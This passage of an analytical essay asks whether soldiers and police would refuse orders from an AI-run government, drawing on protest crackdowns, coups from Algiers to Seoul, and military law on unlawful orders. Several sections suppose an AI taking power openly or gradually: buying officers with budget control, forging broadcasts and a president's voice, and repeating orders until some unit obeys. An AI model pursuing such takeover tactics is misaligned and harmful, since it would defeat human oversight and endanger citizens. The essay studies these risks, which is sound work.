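The chant is a form of fraternization, in which protesters try to make soldiers see them as kin. It seems to work on conscripts, young men who will soon be civilians again. It may have reminded volunteers how different they are from the protesters. Grewal's supplementary materials show that it worked significantly less well on people still serving than on those who had left. This weakens the finding, because only serving soldiers can refuse an order.

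The officers' response to the demand for democratic control is more relevant to an AI-run chain of command. Officers were more likely to expect repression when they thought a new government might take away their power and money. An AI that controlled the budget could protect their pay and privileges, and remind them that the protesters might not.

Across the whole sample, respondents who regretted the 1992 coup were also about 5 points more likely to expect restraint. This effect appeared among older respondents but not among those under 25, who had not lived through the worst of the war. Soldiers may need to see one crackdown go badly before they become wary of another.

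The soldiers' prediction was never fully tested. In April 2019 the army's chief of staff demanded Bouteflika's immediate removal, and the president resigned within hours. In *Why Algeria's army abandoned Bouteflika*, Grewal argued that the generals could not have relied on their conscripts to shoot, and that a president who could barely hand in his own resignation letter was hardly worth defending. No soldier fired on the marchers in the following year. But the army went on ruling and held elections on its own terms. In September 2019 its gendarmes used roadblocks to stop people from the countryside from travelling to the capital. The men at those roadblocks apparently obeyed orders much like an order to a patrol to close a bridge.

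### Why police are more dependable than armies

Grewal notes that police regularly agree to repress protests, while armies are less predictable but more lethal when they take part. In Algeria, the police arrested hundreds of people during the Hirak, usually away from the marches.

One reason soldiers may be more likely than police to refuse is that police break up crowds as part of their ordinary work. They have batons, gas and cells, so they are seldom ordered to carry out a massacre, and each step they take is only a little worse than the last. An infantry company has rifles and armoured vehicles, and its officers trained to fight other armies, so everyone in it can see that an order to clear a square is unusual.

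A force that has already hurt many people has more to fear from a change of government, since a new government might put its members on trial. Croissant and colleagues found that 14 of the 25 armies with bad human rights records used violence against protesters, compared with 5 of the 15 without. The same reasoning applies to police who have spent years beating and arresting the government's opponents.

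Part of the contrast between police and armies arises because governments use them in different situations. Rulers send police to every protest, including hundreds of small ones, and call out the army only when the crowds have become too large for the police. Armies therefore face the hardest cases, when the government already looks weak. Neu (2018) finds that military defection becomes more likely as campaigns grow. Police might refuse just as often if they faced only crowds of that size, and the police in Leipzig did give way to one.

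### Leipzig and Beijing, 1989

On Monday 9 October 1989 the East German authorities prepared to end the weekly demonstrations in Leipzig. The Los Angeles Times' *70,000 Join Protests in E. Germany* reported at the time that police had injured and seized hundreds of protesters in the previous week. Soldiers stood by with tanks and machine guns, and hospitals had stocked extra blood. Egon Krenz, a senior member of the ruling party, had praised China's suppression of its own protesters four months earlier, according to the BBC's *East Germany 1989*.

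Rappler reports that the secret police expected 30,000 people, but about 70,000 came. Local activists had handed out 30,000 leaflets urging both demonstrators and security forces to avoid violence. The police chief suggested a retreat because his men were so heavily outnumbered, according to *October 9, 1989*, a page from Runde Ecke Leipzig, the city's museum of the secret police.

According to Chronik der Mauer, a German history website, the forces were then ordered to protect themselves. Helmut Hackenberg, who headed the party's regional emergency command, told them to take no active steps against the marchers unless they attacked people or buildings or engaged in "anti-state" activity. The marchers attacked nobody. The website says Hackenberg telephoned Krenz in Berlin to ask whether to break up the march at the main station as planned, but by then the question was moot. Erich Honecker,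 the country's leader, was not available. He lost power nine days after the march, and the Berlin Wall opened within a month of it.

Croissant and colleagues count East Germany as a case in which the army stayed in its barracks. But no order to shoot came in Leipzig that evening, so nobody there is known to have disobeyed one. A few local officials saw the crowd, decided the plan would not work, and held back while they asked for instructions. Armies elsewhere have also made their reluctance known early enough that leaders chose not to give the order.

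In Beijing the leaders did give the order. On 18 May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, left hospital to receive his orders. He was told to bring 15,000 men and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the capital within two days. He asked what the "other weapons" in the order were, and learned that they were heavy machine guns.

Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) translates Xu's answers from a leaked video of his court martial. Xu said that the protests were a mass political movement, which the government should handle mainly by political means, and that the police ought to be enough if it needed force. He objected that the lines are clear in a battle, whereas here "good people and bad people are mixed together", and he feared large-scale bloodshed. When his superiors pressed him, he replied that those who had appointed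 him could also dismiss him.

He then passed the order on by telephoning his political commissar, the party's representative at the head of his army, and telling him what the leadership wanted and that he himself disagreed. He told the court that he thought the unit should carry out the order resolutely, and that only he was unwilling to take part. He did not obstruct the troops, and his defence lawyer cited this in asking for leniency. The court sentenced him to five years in prison, according to *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters*.

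The 38th went to Beijing under other officers and, by most accounts, did much of the killing. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* reports that soldiers shot hundreds of unarmed people, and by some estimates thousands, on 3 and 4 June. Croissant and colleagues found isolated reports of soldiers fraternizing with demonstrators, but no unit that joined them. Xu's refusal cleared his own conscience, and he suffered greatly for it, but the government only had to replace him.

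Grewal, like earlier research, attributes the massacre to the protesters' turn from peaceful protest to violence. That violence may help explain how frightened soldiers behaved on the night, but it can't explain the decision to send armoured vehicles and heavy machine guns, because Xu heard about that decision more than two weeks earlier.

Both governments were communist, and neither army had a record of large-scale abuses. Some of the difference in outcome lay in the leadership. Beijing's leaders had made up their minds and kept repeating the order until somebody obeyed. In East Germany, Honecker's colleagues were already worried that his hard line would bring them all down, and his subordinates could not get a decision from Berlin in time. An AI at the head of a government would always be available when a police chief called for instructions.

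### Bangladesh and Iran

In July 2024 students in Bangladesh protested against a quota system for government jobs. Police and paramilitaries shot at them, and the protests became a movement to remove Sheikh Hasina, who had been prime minister for fifteen years. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by the security forces.

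Hasina also sent out the army to enforce a curfew. On the evening of 4 August, the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, met his generals online, and they decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. He then told the prime minister's office that his soldiers could not carry out the lockdown. Reuters reconstructed these events from accounts from two serving officers and an Indian official. The next day, huge crowds marched into Dhaka and Hasina fled to India, while police in parts of the city were still shooting.

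Waker-uz-Zaman was related to Hasina by marriage and had held his post for only six weeks, so she had presumably expected him to be loyal. His army consists of volunteers, which shows that refusal is not limited to conscripts. It had also abandoned a ruler before, in 1990, a case that Croissant and colleagues include in their list of such refusals. The army's decision probably prevented a much larger massacre on 5 August, but it came after three weeks of killing. By then retired officers were openly calling for the troops to return to barracks, and the government had little prospect of recovering.

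Protests began in Iran on 28 December 2025 and spread to more than 200 cities. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the government's response included crimes against humanity, according to a summary by the Center for Human Rights in Iran (2026). The mission found that security forces had killed people on a large scale in all 31 provinces. It verified videos of armed men firing into crowds from rooftops, and witnesses described people shot from behind as they fled. One eye hospital in Tehran treated more than 700 people in three days.

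The Iranian government puts the death toll at 3,117. The mission could not establish its own figure but had strong grounds to believe the true toll is significantly higher. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the organisation Iran Human Rights has identified more than 4,200 of the dead by name and regards this as a minimum. At least 3,356 of them died on 8 and 9 January. The authorities cut off the internet nationwide on the evening of 8 January, and many people who went out the next day did not know how many had died the night before.

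Soldiers and police may have refused or shirked in particular places, and a government that hides its victims would be unlikely to publicise this. But killing on this scale in every province means enough of them obeyed nearly everywhere.

Shared origins with protesters cannot alone explain why Iran's forces were less reluctant to act than Bangladesh's, because Iran has conscription and Bangladesh does not. The forces also differed in what they stood to lose. Bangladesh's army could expect to keep its budget and reputation if Hasina fell. Iran's rulers have long relied on the Revolutionary Guards, a separate force whose future depends on theirs, and the country's forces had violently put down earlier protests. Iranian officials also called the protesters terrorists and foreign agents, which gave the men who fired a reason to think of them as enemies. The speed of the killing may have mattered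 too. Bangladesh's generals had three weeks to watch opinion turn against the government, while most of the deaths in Iran happened within two days, during a blackout.

### What the refusals have in common

The orders that armies have refused have usually been obviously violent. Xu suggested moving the army to the suburbs of Beijing, but he objected to taking machine guns into a crowd. Algerian gendarmes were willing to close roads, and the Leipzig police had made arrests all week. But soldiers have often obeyed orders that were just as obviously violent, as they did in Iran.

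Soldiers are also thought to be more likely to refuse when the protesters resemble their own families, but this resemblance alone predicts little. Grewal's findings on conscripts give the idea some support, as does the opposite case of Bahrain, where a largely Sunni army put down mainly Shia protesters in 2011. But according to Croissant and colleagues, the protesters were socially diverse and not very different from the army in 19 of the 21 episodes where it abandoned the ruler, and also in 15 of the 19 where it attacked the protesters.

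The government's weakness distinguishes the cases better. Bouteflika could hardly move, Honecker's allies were deserting him, and Hasina had lost control of the streets. China's leaders in 1989 and Iran's in 2026 had shown that they meant to stay and would use whatever force it took. But a government looks weak partly because people doubt that its army will fight for it, so soldiers who are waiting to see whether it will fall are largely waiting to see what other soldiers do.

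Officers might find it hard to judge whether an AI-run government would last. It would have no ruler whose failing health they could observe, but it would also have no heir, and perhaps no party or sect whose members expected to share its fate. Officers who could not see who would protect them in five years might be quicker to look for someone else to serve.

In Leipzig, Algiers and Dhaka, a few senior people decided not to act against the crowds, knowing that the ranks below might not obey. If software replaced people like Hackenberg and Waker-uz-Zaman, it could repeat the order until a unit complied, as China's leaders did. Any refusal would then have to come from sergeants and privates, who have far less information and much more reason to fear being the only ones to refuse.

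### Why fewer campaigns succeed now

Nonviolent campaigns win less often than they used to. Chenoweth's 2020 article in the Journal of Democracy, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, reported that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% have since 2010. Violent campaigns have done even worse, with about 8% succeeding since 2010.

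Chenoweth offers several explanations. The average campaign's peak turnout fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Campaigns rely more on marches, which governments can outlast, and less on strikes, which cost governments money. Organisers can assemble a crowd quickly through social media, but the police can read the same messages. More campaigns have a violent fringe, which makes it easier for governments to justify force to their troops. Governments have also studied each other's failures and learned to divide movements before they grow.

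It is less clear that soldiers have become more obedient. The army abandoned the ruler in 13 of the 21 episodes that Croissant and colleagues list from 1974 to 1999, and in 4 of the 8 from 2011 to 2014, although three of those four were coups. These numbers are small and stop in 2014, but they show no collapse in armies' willingness to refuse. Governments may be winning more often because they deal with protest earlier, through surveillance, arrests and police, and so less often need soldiers to fire on large crowds. An AI that was good at this work would seldom have to give soldiers that order, which is the one they are most likely to refuse.

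## Whom do soldiers obey when it is disputed who commands?

In Leipzig and Dhaka nobody doubted who the government was, and the forces only had to decide how much they would do for it. In a coup, an officer may get opposite orders from two people who both claim to command him. When Milgram had two experimenters disagree, nearly every volunteer stopped, but the volunteers could then go home, whereas an officer who does nothing during a coup must later answer to whoever won. Officers would be in much the same position if an AI openly took over a government, but if it took over without announcing it, they might not know there was anything to dispute.

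### Singh's theory

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studies how officers choose whom to obey when command is disputed. He draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a list of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He rejects two common views, that a coup is a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side and that it is a kind of election won by the side with more support.

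Singh thinks coups are coordination problems, in which each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Officers on both sides belong to the same army and mostly don't want to fight each other. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the officers Singh interviewed were unwilling to sacrifice their men to a lost cause or to start a firefight between units. So each officer tries to join the side he expects to win, which makes that side more likely to win.

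Plotters therefore try to make success look settled before it is. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book of the same title. Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, describes one method in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotters call the senior commanders together and announce that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup. Each commander thinks the others may already be in on it, so nobody objects, and each takes the others' silence as agreement. Davidson adds that a tenth of an army can win this way if the rest would have preferred the old government but do not know that about one another.

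Plotters can also seize the main radio station. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), Singh would advise them to leave out their grievances and say that they have already won and that everybody important supports them.

### How good is the evidence?

Singh sorts coup plotters into three groups by rank. The top group is usually generals, the middle group is the majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels who command the fighting units, and the bottom group is captains, junior officers and enlisted men. He finds that coups succeed more often when their leaders rank higher. This counts against the view that coups are battles, because colonels and majors are closer to the troops than generals are. Singh thinks generals succeed more often because they can more credibly claim to speak for the whole army.

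*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) found a similar pattern in its own list of 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017, of which 229 succeeded. It classified plotters by closeness to political power instead of rank, and insiders were much more likely to succeed. Colonel Nasser, for example, counts as an outsider in Egypt's 1952 coup but as an insider in the 1954 coup, because by then he sat in the ruling junta.

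Neither finding proves that expectations were the cause. Sutton points out that senior officers may simply control more force. Capozza adds in *When Coups Win* that plotters choose when to move, and they do so as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution. Success rates therefore partly reflect how much risk plotters will accept. On that reasoning, generals might win more often because they have more to lose and wait for better odds.

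The evidence on broadcasting, mainly from individual cases, is mixed. Singh blames a garbled message for the failure of Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela, since the attempt had wide support. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the radio and confused senior officers enough to keep them from resisting, but loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan reached the country through a mobile phone, and crowds then surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that neither side in a modern country can expect to silence the other, so both will broadcast at once.

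### Do grievances and loyalties decide instead?

Orbach also thinks Singh leaves out what officers believe. He has studied the German officers who tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944 and the Japanese junior officers who occupied central Tokyo in February 1936. The German plotters assured their colleagues that the whole army had joined them, and for some hours many believed it. Once the radio announced that Hitler was alive, the assurances stopped working, because everyone assumed that German soldiers would not act against him while he lived. In Tokyo some undecided officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. Because those officers regarded the emperor as divine, his order mattered more to them than any rumour about who was winning.

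Singh bases his reply on his interviews, in which most of the Ghanaian officers said that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, and that self-interest and responsibility for their men had pushed them towards the likely winner. This testimony is useful, but an officer who picked the winning side may prefer to remember that he did it to spare his soldiers. In addition, seven of the eight coups Singh examined closely happened in Ghana. Officers may care less about who holds power in a country where it has changed hands by force several times than they would under an emperor or a long-established constitution.

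The German case is easier to reconcile with Singh than the Japanese one. An officer in Berlin who felt no loyalty to Hitler could still abandon the plot if he thought other soldiers were loyal. Loyalty can influence people who don't share it if they expect it in others, but somebody has to hold it sincerely for them to expect it.

### When is it worth refusing?

A simple model shows how much depends on expectations. Suppose that a soldier who obeys neither gains nor loses. If he refuses and too few others do, he suffers a punishment P. If he refuses and enough others do, he gets a benefit B, such as an end to orders that he hates. Let *p* be the chance, in his own estimate, that enough others will refuse. On average refusing brings him *p* × B − (1 − *p*) × P, which is greater than zero only when

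*p* > P / (P + B).

If P is 9 and B is 1, a soldier needs to be more than 90% sure that the others will refuse before he does, compared with more than 50% if both are 1. In the first case, every soldier could want to refuse and think it 80% likely that the others would, and they would all still obey. They would all refuse if each became certain that the others would, even if their wishes stayed the same.

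This calculation can also include grievances and loyalties. A soldier who hates the plotters may put B at 9 instead of 1, which lowers his requirement from 90% to 50%. Fear of a later trial also lowers it. If soldiers who obeyed the losing side can expect a punishment C, refusing becomes worthwhile at P / (P + B + C), which is again 50% when P is 9, B is 1 and C is 8. A soldier who would rather be shot than fire on a crowd will refuse whatever the odds, and his refusal may lead others to refuse.

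Granovetter (1978) modeled how riots develop when people differ in this way, and the reasoning carries over to soldiers. Each soldier has a refusal threshold, the number of others who must already have refused before he will. If 100 soldiers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the soldier with a threshold of 0 refuses first. His refusal is enough for the soldier with a threshold of 1 to join him, their two refusals are enough for the next soldier, and so on until all 100 have refused.

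If a single soldier's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first man still refuses, but everyone else is waiting for at least two refusals. Nobody joins him, so he faces a court martial alone. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, so no survey of the soldiers' attitudes could have distinguished the two companies.

Real soldiers are less mechanical. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how people behave makes the outcome less sensitive to such small differences. In the second company, if any one of the waiting soldiers also refused, because he lost his temper or misunderstood his orders, there would be two refusals and the rest would follow one by one. Even a lorry breaking down can help refusal spread if the men behind mistake it for a refusal.

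All of this requires soldiers to see what others do. Shirking is safer than open refusal because it is hard to see, but for the same reason it does little to encourage anyone else. A public signal, such as a broadcast, avoids this problem because it reaches everyone at once and lets each listener know that the others have heard it too. In Tyson and Smith's (2016) mathematical model, public information has an even greater effect because the government's own supporters have difficulty coordinating.

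### Algiers, 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, French generals led by Maurice Challe seized Algiers with a regiment of Foreign Legion paratroopers. They wanted to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria, where France had been fighting an independence movement since 1954. They took the radio station and announced that the army was in control, much as Singh would advise. But most of the roughly 400,000 French soldiers in Algeria were conscripts, who did not much want to prolong the war.

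On the evening of 23 April, de Gaulle appeared on television in his old general's uniform, and radio stations carried the speech. He mocked the plotters as a handful of retired generals and forbade any soldier to carry out their orders. Conscripts in barracks and remote posts heard him on transistor radios, which ran on batteries and did not depend on the army's communications. In many units they then refused to move, disabled vehicles or told their officers they would obey only the government in Paris. The coup collapsed on the night of 25 April.

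The speech changed several of the model's numbers at once. A conscript who disobeyed his colonel had the president's order to do so, which made punishment less likely, while one who obeyed the colonel risked a trial later. Everyone in the barracks had heard the same speech, so each conscript could guess what the others were thinking.

De Gaulle's speech, which conscripts heard on transistor radios, probably finished off a coup that was already short of support. General Henri de Pouilly, who commanded in Oran, had declined to join before the speech, and several other commanders were hesitating. The conscripts' conduct is still good evidence that ordinary soldiers can choose between commanders when a recognised authority tells them to.

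### Moscow, 1991

The Soviet plotters of August 1991 looked much stronger than Challe. They included the vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. On 18 August they confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea. The next day they announced that an emergency committee had taken over, and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, whom Russians had elected president of their republic two months earlier, climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and declared the committee's orders illegal.

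Singh regards this as a hard case for his own theory, because top army generals backed the coup and it still failed. According to Orbach, Singh's explanation is that Yeltsin's side won the contest over expectations. It spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old men without support and that officers and soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. Much of this was untrue, but the committee came to believe that its troops would not obey and called off the attack on the parliament at the last moment.

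The KGB's Alpha unit was supposed to lead the assault. Its officers looked over the site, where thousands of people had gathered behind barricades, and judged that an attack would kill a great many of them. Accounts differ on whether they refused a final order or never received one. As in Leipzig, the leaders' doubts that their forces would obey may have mattered more than any single refusal.

The plotters held nearly every office from which the Soviet state gave orders. Under an undisputed government, that would have been enough to secure obedience, as it was with the officials who kept working under Vichy. But the offices no longer secured it once another elected leader was telling soldiers, in front of cameras, that the plotters had broken the law.

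### Seoul, 3 December 2024

South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol attempted a self-coup, in which a sitting leader breaks the law to escape its limits. He declared martial law late in the evening. The opposition controlled the National Assembly, and the constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all its members demand it. Yoon therefore had to prevent a majority, 151 of the 300 lawmakers, from meeting and voting. The times below are approximate.

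| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| 22:30 | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 22:50 to 23:30 | The Capital Defence Command withholds clearance for special forces helicopters to enter Seoul's restricted airspace |
| 23:00 | A decree bans all political activity |
| 23:40 | Police close the Assembly's gates to everyone, including lawmakers, after briefly letting some through |
| 23:50 | The first helicopters land at the Assembly |
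| 00:30 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building; commanders receive orders to remove lawmakers |
| 01:00 | The 190 lawmakers present vote unanimously to end martial law |
| After 01:00 | Troops begin to leave |
| 04:30 | Yoon lifts martial law |

The police mostly obeyed orders. A Seoul court found in February 2026 that their chiefs had let soldiers into the Assembly compound while keeping lawmakers out. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon's defense minister gets 30 years as others face prison* (2026) reports that the head of the Assembly's police guard kept blocking lawmakers while Assembly officials protested to him directly. Many lawmakers got in by climbing the fence.

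The most consequential delay came from an ordinary airspace rule and had little to do with conscience. The special forces' helicopters needed permission to fly over central Seoul, and the plotters had neglected to arrange an exception. Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defence Command held the helicopters back three times because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. Army headquarters overruled him after about forty minutes. If the helicopters had arrived that much sooner, soldiers might have secured the chamber before enough lawmakers reached it.

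More deliberate refusals came after midnight. According to the indictment cited in CNA's *South Korea ex-commanders jailed up to 18 years over martial law*, Yoon had told Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defence Command, that troops could shoot if necessary to get in and should "drag out" politicians. Lee passed on an order to remove lawmakers. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who received it, later testified that he told Lee his unit could not do this alone and asked him to take it up with the special forces. Cho also told the troops following him to wait and not to cross the Seogang Bridge. He doubted that the order was legal or practical, but raised only the practical objection with Lee.

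At the Defence Counterintelligence Command, military lawyers objected to a plan to seize computer servers from the election commission. A senior officer there then had the teams wait at a distance from the buildings. This is the clearest case of refusal on legal grounds that night, and it was possible partly because someone had consulted the lawyers.

Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, is harder to classify. Yoon told him to get inside the Assembly quickly because it did not yet have a quorum. Three days later Kwak said publicly that he had judged an order to drag out lawmakers plainly illegal and had not carried it out. But the court that tried him found that he had taken the leading part in sending special forces to the Assembly and trying to prevent the vote. It reduced his sentence because he had cooperated with investigators from the start. His case is a reason not to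 count refusals from what commanders say after a coup has failed.

The Seoul Central District Court convicted five commanders on 21 September 2026 and considered why the soldiers had used so little force. 최 (2026) reports the court's reasoning in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*, an article from the Korean news site iNews24. Lee had ordered his men to go unarmed, and Park An-su, the army chief, had forbidden the special forces to use tasers and blank rounds. The court gave both men some credit for this, but it attributed the absence of direct force at the scene to the resistance of citizens and to field commanders and soldiers who carried out their task passively.

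Soldiers acted "passively" for different reasons. Some had set out expecting trouble with North Korea and did not know why they were at their own parliament. Others presumably feared a trial, or disliked shoving office workers and elderly protesters. The court's finding establishes that reluctance lower down the chain of command made a difference, but not how much of it was principled. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* claims that commanders' refusals probably prevented something worse. That seems right about officers like Cho, but the most senior commanders mostly obeyed.

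The five commanders who obeyed received between 9 and 18 years in prison, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026) reports that Kim Hyun-tae, whose special forces troops broke the Assembly's windows and cut its power, got 12 years. Yoon received a life sentence for insurrection, and the appeal ruling is due on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). South Korean officers can now assign a much higher value to C, the penalty for having obeyed the losing side.

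The president's bodyguards faced a similar choice a few weeks later. On 3 January 2025, after the Assembly had impeached Yoon, investigators came to his residence with a warrant, and about 200 guards and soldiers blocked their way until the investigators left. Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that Yoon received a separate seven-year term for offences that included this use of the guards. On 15 January the investigators returned with far more police, after warning that they would arrest anyone who obstructed them. Most of the guards stayed out of the way. Their opinion of Yoon is unlikely to have changed much in twelve days, but they had probably changed their minds about what the other guards would do.

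### If the new commander were an AI

In Algiers, Moscow and Seoul, soldiers could turn to a visible rival authority. De Gaulle and Yeltsin had won elections, and the South Korean Assembly had the constitutional power to end martial law. Each also gave a public signal, by speech or by vote, so soldiers knew that others had heard it too. The soldiers also had time to hesitate, though in Seoul only about two and a half hours passed between the declaration of martial law and the vote.

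An AI that seized a government openly might leave all of this in place. Deposed ministers would still claim their offices, and every officer would learn from the announcement of the takeover that command was in dispute. Controlling the ministries would not settle the dispute, as the Moscow plotters discovered. An AI would, however, be well equipped to influence what people expected others to do. Yeltsin's side used rumours to persuade the committee that it was losing its army. An AI could send each garrison convincing fake messages from neighbouring garrisons, and might forge a president's voice ordering everyone to cooperate. Loyal officials could try the same tricks. Soldiers would then have trouble believing any message, and most would probably wait for one they could confirm.

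Troops' waiting hurt the plotters in all three countries because they needed troops to do something difficult within hours or days. It would also hurt an AI that needed troops to storm a parliament, but it would help one that already held the offices and needed nothing unusual from the troops right away.

The German plotters of 1944 came closer than the others to a quiet change of command. They sent their orders through normal army channels, under an existing emergency plan called Valkyrie, and a battalion in Berlin sealed off the government quarter. Its commander, Major Otto Remer, thought the orders were lawful and did not know he was helping a coup. But Hitler was still alive, and that evening Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, put Remer on the telephone to him. Remer recognised Hitler's voice and changed sides.

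If command passed to an AI gradually, as officers stopped reading the drafts they signed, there might be no such person to telephone. The minister would say he was in charge and believe it, and no date or broadcast would mark the change of control. A sergeant who suspected the truth would have to guess how many others suspected it too, while they made the same guess about him. With P at 9 and B at 1, he would need to be more than 90% sure that enough of them would act before acting himself.

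A minister could still turn a gradual change into an open dispute by resigning and explaining why, or a parliament could do so by voting to take certain decisions back from the software. Soldiers would then have the rival authority and the public signal they had lacked. South Korean lawmakers knew what to vote on because Yoon had announced martial law on television, but after a gradual change someone would first have to find out who was making the decisions.

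## Does the law let a soldier or police officer refuse an order that a machine wrote?

A sergeant might suspect that software was running his chain of command. If no president or parliament told him that his orders were illegal, he would have to rely on the general law of superior orders, which legislators wrote with human commanders in mind.

### The duty to obey and where it stops

Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the statute that governs the American armed forces, makes it a crime to wilfully disobey a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, or death in wartime. Article 92 covers regulations and other lawful orders, with lower penalties. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook for lawyers, reprints these articles with extracts from the Manual for Courts-Martial, which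 explains how military courts apply them. Under the Manual, a court may presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it does so at his own risk. Neither his conscience nor his religion excuses disobedience.

The presumption that an order is lawful does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires troops to refuse clearly illegal orders, such as an order to fire on shipwrecked people. But troops do not have to search their orders for doubtful points of law.

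Lawyers call an order manifestly unlawful if any ordinary soldier would recognise it as illegal. In the best-known case, a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. Calley claimed he had been following orders. According to War on the Rocks, an American publication on military affairs, the court replied that even "the most ignorant person in the United States Army in Vietnam" would have known such an order was illegal.

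A soldier therefore has to guess how a judge will later classify the order.

| | Judge finds the order lawful | Judge finds the order unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier obeyed | No offence | Guilty of any crime he committed, but only if he knew the order was unlawful or an ordinary person would have known |
| Soldier refused | Guilty of disobedience | Not guilty of disobedience |

If an order isn't obviously illegal, a soldier who obeys it is legally safe however a judge later rules, while one who refuses is at risk if the judge finds the order lawful. This gives a soldier in doubt a strong reason to obey. *Refusing Unlawful Orders*, a fact sheet for Congress from the Project On Government Oversight, adds that the chain of command that gave the order also leads the prosecution of anyone who refuses it.

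Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law*, points out that the Uniform Code of Military Justice neither defines an unlawful order nor makes it a crime to obey one. The duty to refuse is a strong professional norm, but a court can punish a soldier only for what he did under the order. If a private is ordered to close a bridge and closing it is not itself a crime, a court cannot punish him for obeying.

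Refusal has a better chance of working when soldiers refuse together, but they may also face a heavier punishment than a soldier who refuses alone. Under Article 94, refusing orders in concert with others, with intent to override lawful military authority, is mutiny, and the maximum penalty is death. They would have a defence if the authority was not lawful, but they would find out only at their trial whether that defence held.

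Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, deals with soldiers who have already obeyed. A soldier who committed a war crime under orders escapes responsibility only if he had a legal duty to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The article does not give soldiers a general right to refuse orders, and the United States has not joined the court.

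Germany gives its soldiers more freedom to refuse orders. Under section 11 of the Soldiers Act of 1956, a soldier must not obey an order if doing so would be a crime. He may also ignore an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. If he wrongly thinks an order is of that kind, the law excuses him only if he could not have avoided the mistake and nobody could reasonably have expected him to use legal remedies instead.

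### How police law differs

Most police officers are civilians, so one who refuses an order usually risks his job rather than prison. German police are civil servants, and an officer who doubts that an order is lawful must tell his superior, and then the next superior up. If that person confirms the order, the officer must carry it out but is no longer responsible for it, unless it violates human dignity or he can see that carrying it out would be an offence. He can demand the confirmation in writing. If he questioned an order that software had drafted, a second human would have to confirm it before he was bound to carry it out.

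In British law, an officer who arrests someone on suspicion must also personally know of reasonable grounds for it. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), the House of Lords held that an instruction from a superior does not by itself give an officer reasonable suspicion, though a briefing can. A constable therefore could not lawfully arrest someone on suspicion if an AI sent him only a name, but he probably could if it added a plausible paragraph of intelligence. American officers have more freedom to act on somebody else's word. Under *United States v. Hensley* (1985), they may stop a person because another department has issued a wanted notice, provided that department had sufficient grounds.

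### Could an AI be a superior?

These laws apply to orders given by a person. Article 90 covers commands from a "superior commissioned officer", and the soldier must know that the person giving the order is one. Article 92 covers orders "issued by a member of the armed forces". Software is neither an officer nor a member of the armed forces. The person giving the order need not be a soldier. According to Lawfare, it is also an offence to disobey a general order from a civilian such as the secretary of the army. Congress could presumably pass a law giving software a comparable status, but it has not.

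The German Soldiers Act defines a superior as whoever has authority to give a soldier orders, which most naturally means a person. The Rome Statute refers to orders "of a Government or of a superior", so a court might treat an instruction that an AI issued in the government's name as a government order. No precedent settles the matter in any of these systems. The nearest American cases concern human commanders who took little or no part in orders issued under their authority.

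### The colonel signs without reading

Suppose an AI drafts an order to detain a man who organises demonstrations, a colonel signs it unread, and a lieutenant takes a squad to the man's house. The order is normally the colonel's, because he had the authority to issue it and chose to do so. Commanders have always signed papers that their staffs wrote, and under the Manual the form of an order and the way it reaches a soldier do not matter. If the detention is illegal, the colonel cannot defend himself by saying that he never read the order.

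The closest precedent is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *United States v. Ranney* (2009). In 2004 security forces on Okinawa caught an air force sergeant driving drunk and sent him a form letter that revoked his driving privileges for a year. It carried the preprinted signature of a lieutenant colonel, who did not know that it had gone out. The sergeant drove anyway and had an accident. By three votes to two, the judges held that he had not disobeyed a superior officer's personal command under Article 90. But they found him guilty under Article 92 of failing to obey a lawful order, since the letter had the officer's authority behind it. (A later decision overruled *Ranney* on a different point.)

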